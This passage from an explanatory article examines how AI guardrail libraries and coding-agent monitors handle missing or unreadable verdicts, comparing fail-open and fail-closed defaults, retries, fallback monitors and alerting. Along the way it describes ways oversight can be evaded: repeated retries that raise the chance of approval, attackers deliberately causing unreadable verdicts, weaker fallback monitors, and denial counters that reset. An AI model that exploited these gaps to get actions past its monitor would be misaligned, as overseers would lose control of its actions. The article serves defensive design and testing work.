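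| NVIDIA's parser for reasoning monitors | The verdict doesn't parse | Block |
| Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety* | The verdict is missing or doesn't parse | Block |
| Penserai | A timeout, failed call, rate limit or JSON error | Block |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | The check fails, or its result is unreadable | Block |

In OpenAI's library, each check returns a field called `tripwire_triggered`, which is true if the check found a violation. When a check fails to run, the library sets the field to false, the same value a harmless message gets, and continues. An application that reads only this field can't tell a message that passed the check from one that no model examined. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, so one typing mistake could disable a check for every request while the application seemed to work.

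A developer can avoid this by turning on strict mode, which raises an exception when a check fails. In the TypeScript version of the library, OpenAI provides a second field, `executionFailed`, to mark a check that did not run. *Quickstart* doesn't cover a model that runs but gives a malformed answer, so a developer would need to test that case.

OpenAI and Mend both call their permissive default "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure". Locksmiths use the words the same way. A fail-safe door unlocks when the power goes out so that people can escape. But in computer security, since Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the phrase in 1975, "fail-safe defaults" has meant refusing access unless something grants it. A team that writes "the monitor must be fail-safe" in a specification could get either behaviour, so "block" and "pass" are clearer terms.

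LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, has a setting that is easy to misread. Its judge scores content from 0 to 100, and `on_failure: block` blocks content that scores below a threshold. If the judge itself fails, or its verdict doesn't parse, the content goes through even with this setting. LiteLLM does parse JSON verdicts that the judge has wrapped in Markdown formatting. This tolerance probably makes the system safer, because under a permissive default, content goes through whenever the parser rejects its verdict, even if the judge scored it below the threshold.

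NVIDIA's Nemotron reasoning monitor gives one verdict on a user's prompt and another on the chatbot's reply. If a verdict doesn't parse, NVIDIA's helper function returns "harmful", just as it does when the monitor's verdict is harmful. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the monitor also blocks the content, but it adds the same parse-failure mark that it uses for OpenAI's model.

If a reasoning monitor uses up its tokens and returns empty text, NVIDIA's library logs a warning and passes the text to the parser, which NVIDIA says "typically" treats it as unsafe. But developers can supply their own parser, and one that approved every message unless the monitor's reply contained "unsafe" would approve a message when the reply was empty.

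### Five thousand unreadable verdicts

If a company runs a million checks a day and 0.5% of the verdicts are unreadable, failing closed blocks 5,000 actions a day for this reason alone.

Retrying may remove nearly all of these blocks or none of them. If each attempt fails independently of the last, one retry leaves 0.5% of the 5,000, or 25. If the cause of the first failure persists, all 5,000 fail again. A real system will probably have both kinds of failure, so the middle column below assumes that 1,000 have a lasting cause and the other 4,000 occur at random.

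| Retries | All independent | One fifth lasting | All lasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One | 25 | 1,016 | 5,000 |
| Two | Almost none | About 1,000 | 5,000 |

In the mixed case, the first retry recovers 3,984 verdicts and the second only about 16. A team can estimate how many of its own failures have a lasting cause from the share that the first retry resolves. If most of the remaining failures have a lasting cause, further identical retries are hardly worth making.

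Retrying can help after a dropped connection or a brief overload, since these tend to go away. It won't help if the transcript is too long for the monitor, or if the monitor refuses and responds to the same text in the same way. The software can also make a failure persist. In version 0.20.0 of its library, NVIDIA set the monitor's temperature almost to zero, so a retry would usually give much the same reply. If a developer turned on caching, the library also stored the parsed result and reused it for the same prompt, so a block caused by an unreadable verdict could recur without another call to the monitor. That version also gave the monitor only three tokens by default, too few for any model that reasons before giving its verdict.

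A retry is more useful if it changes whatever caused the failure. Anthropic documents how Claude Code handles failed requests to models in general. It retries temporary faults up to ten times, with increasing waits. If a request is too long because of the space reserved for the reply, Claude Code reserves less space before retrying, since the same request would fail again. It doesn't retry a request that an organisation's policy has denied, because the content would be the same.

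A monitor that ran out of tokens needs a higher limit or a shorter input. NVIDIA's example for reasoning monitors sets the limit at 2,048 tokens, twice the default. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), an article on an independent blog, reports that OpenAI's Codex now sends its reviewer only what was added to the transcript since the last review, which makes the reviewer's context less likely to overflow.

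Guardrails AI, which makes a library for checking model output, lists incorrectly structured replies with timeouts and rate limits as errors to retry. The library waits longer before each retry, until the wait reaches 60 seconds. Waiting gives an overloaded server time to recover, but it doesn't correct a model's misunderstanding of the format.

Retrying until a readable verdict appears is also risky, for the same reason that masking can be. Take the uncertain monitor from the discussion of constrained decoding, which answers "safe" 3% of the time, "unsafe" 2% of the time, and something unreadable otherwise. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting "safe" within n attempts is

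0.60 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

The chance of approval is 3% with one attempt, about 6% with two, and 26% with eleven (the first plus ten retries). With no limit on retries, it reaches 60%, the same as with a mask. The increase comes from giving the monitor more chances to approve, since its confidence hasn't changed.

Conductor, a tool for running automated workflows, has an example that limits a related loop. When a judge rejects a chatbot's answer, the workflow repairs the answer once, judges it again, and stops if the answer fails again. According to the documentation, an unlimited loop wastes tokens and eventually returns something that "merely evades the judge".

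### What failing open assumes

At 0.5%, failing open can look like a small risk, because the monitor still judges 99.5% of actions. But the number of harmful actions that pass unjudged depends on a different rate:

number of checks × P(harmful) × P(unreadable, given harmful)

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and any action with an unreadable verdict goes through. If 0.5% of verdicts are unreadable, regardless of whether the action is harmful, five harmful actions go through unjudged each day. If the monitor fails to give a readable verdict on a fifth of the harmful actions, 200 go through. The total number of unreadable verdicts could be 5,000 in both cases, so the overall failure rate wouldn't reveal the difference.

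If the monitor wrongly approved 5% of the 800 harmful actions it did judge, it would let through 40, far fewer than the 200 approved by default. The company could spend months improving the monitor's judgement while most of the harm came from actions approved by default.

A fifth is a plausible share of verdicts to be unreadable. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, some models misformatted roughly that share of their replies when judging attempts to break another model's safety rules. A tolerant parser would recover some of those verdicts, but the usual causes of unreadable verdicts tend to occur with difficult or hostile material. The monitor may refuse to discuss the material. A complicated case takes more reasoning, so the monitor is more likely to run out of tokens. Whoever wrote the content may also be trying to make the monitor fail.

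Anthropic documents one such connection in Claude Code. Its monitor can fail to produce a verdict because a separate safety check refuses the monitor's request. If that check responds to the request's content, verdicts will be missing most often for the actions that look most dangerous. Claude Code blocks these actions, so the refusal does no harm beyond a delay. If it allowed them by default, the safety check could disable the monitor.

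A team can check whether unreadable verdicts are linked to harm by having people label a random sample of the actions behind them. If harm is much more common in the sample than in ordinary traffic, the overall rate of harm understates the danger of failing open, that is, of allowing actions when no verdict can be read. The result applies only to past traffic. An attacker who learned that the system fails open would have a reason to cause unreadable verdicts, and harm would then become more common among them.

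### A second monitor or a person

Switching to a different model may produce a readable verdict, particularly if the first model refused to answer or its provider had an outage. It helps less if the input is too long for both models. If the second monitor is smaller and easier to mislead, switching also weakens the review, and an attacker gains by making the first monitor fail. LiteLLM turns off retries and the usual fallback models for its judge so that the model the developer chose "stays authoritative".

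In many Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the agent's actions. If the server doesn't review the session at all, perhaps because a company's proxy removed the request for review, Claude Code itself sends the actions to a monitor. If the server does review the session but returns no verdict on a particular action, Claude Code denies that action rather than sending it to the other monitor.

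Referring every unreadable verdict to staff would be expensive. At a minute each, 5,000 decisions a day would take 83 hours, the work of more than ten people. In the mixed example, one retry leaves 1,016, which is work for about two people. If failures were independent, one retry would leave 25, which would take less than half an hour.

A coding agent usually has a user nearby, so the work of reviewing blocked actions is spread across many users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users may not examine these requests closely, though. Anthropic found earlier that people accepted 93% of approval requests, which is a good reason to refer only a few. When an automated run has nobody to ask, Claude Code leaves the action undone and lets the agent continue with other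 work.

Claude Code makes an exception for reports from subagents, which are helpers that the main agent has started. The monitor normally reviews a subagent's work before the main agent reads its report. If the monitor is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway and adds a note that the main agent should verify the work. This is easier to justify than running an unreviewed command, because the subagent's individual actions have already been through the usual checks. But the note only works if the main agent, which is a language model, is careful with text that may contain hostile instructions.

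### When the monitor goes down

The main objection to failing closed is that a fault in the monitor disrupts the whole service. At a million checks a day, or about 694 a minute, a ten-minute monitor outage would block nearly 7,000 actions, more than a full day's ordinary failures. TrueFoundry gave this reason for its permissive default, which kept customers' applications available when a provider of checks had problems.

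Heavy traffic can cause the same trouble without an outage. According to tianpan.co, companies often give the monitor only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it is the first part to overload. Retries then add to the load. If every check times out and the software retries each one once, the monitor receives twice as many requests.

Failing open, which means letting requests through when no verdict can be read, doesn't always keep the service running. LiteLLM warns that if the judge shares a deployment with the model that serves users, repeated judge failures can make the gateway temporarily stop sending requests to that deployment. Users could then lose access to the main model.

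The objection to failing closed is much weaker if fewer actions need a verdict. Claude Code lets an agent read files and make most edits in its working folder without consulting the monitor. The agent can still do that work while the monitor is down, so failing closed mainly stops shell commands and network operations.

A company can also choose a different default for each check. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (2026) suggests that a filter for obvious personal details could fail open, with a log entry and a later retry, because a few missed details are annoying but recoverable. A monitor guarding a system that can issue refunds or send emails should probably fail closed. The post recommends writing the choice in the code, with a comment explaining it, so that nobody unknowingly inherits a library's default. Some personal details can't be made private again once a stranger has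 read them, so whether the filter should fail open depends on whose details they are.

TrueFoundry's newer documentation describes a choice of enforcement strategies for each check. Each strategy covers both violations and errors, and the one called "Enforce" blocks in both cases.

Failing closed is less disruptive when the system reports each kind of failure separately. Anthropic has different messages for a transcript that was too long, a request that a safety check refused, and a server that returned no verdict for ten responses in a row. The user then knows whether to shorten the session, rephrase the task or wait. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the coding agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Without that information, the agent might abandon a good approach.

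*When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* reports that when Codex's reviewer finished without giving an assessment, the software denied the action and rated it high risk. Anyone counting dangerous commands in the log would have included those for which the reviewer gave no assessment. This is another case of one field having two meanings, here a high-risk verdict and a missing one, although this time the error is on the side of caution.

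Giving unreadable verdicts their own state also makes it possible to count them separately, as Penserai's gateway does. In the example, the company should expect about 208 an hour. If they occur at random and traffic is steady, the hourly count will usually be between 180 and 237, so an alert set at 300 would almost never go off by chance. It would catch an outage or a bad update within the hour.

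The same alert would miss an attacker who caused twenty unreadable verdicts in a day, because twenty would not stand out among 5,000. Counting unreadable verdicts by user or session is more sensitive. If checks fail independently 0.5% of the time, the chance that three particular checks in a row all fail is one in eight million, so a session with three failures in a row almost certainly has a lasting cause. Claude Code allows more failures than this, and can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row with no verdict from the server.

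A team that limits consecutive denials must also decide whether a missing verdict counts as one. If it does, a faulty monitor can stop honest work. If it resets the count, as any outcome other than a denial does in Codex, an agent could make more attempts than the limit was meant to allow. The simplest arrangement is to leave the denial count unchanged when a verdict is missing and to limit missing verdicts separately.

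Most of these defaults don't take effect in normal operation, so a team should trigger them deliberately before release. It can send the parser an empty reply, a truncated reply and a refusal, and disconnect the monitor, checking each time whether the action runs and what the log records. tianpan.co also recommends load-testing the service with its checks switched on, which would show whether the monitor starts to time out before the main model does.
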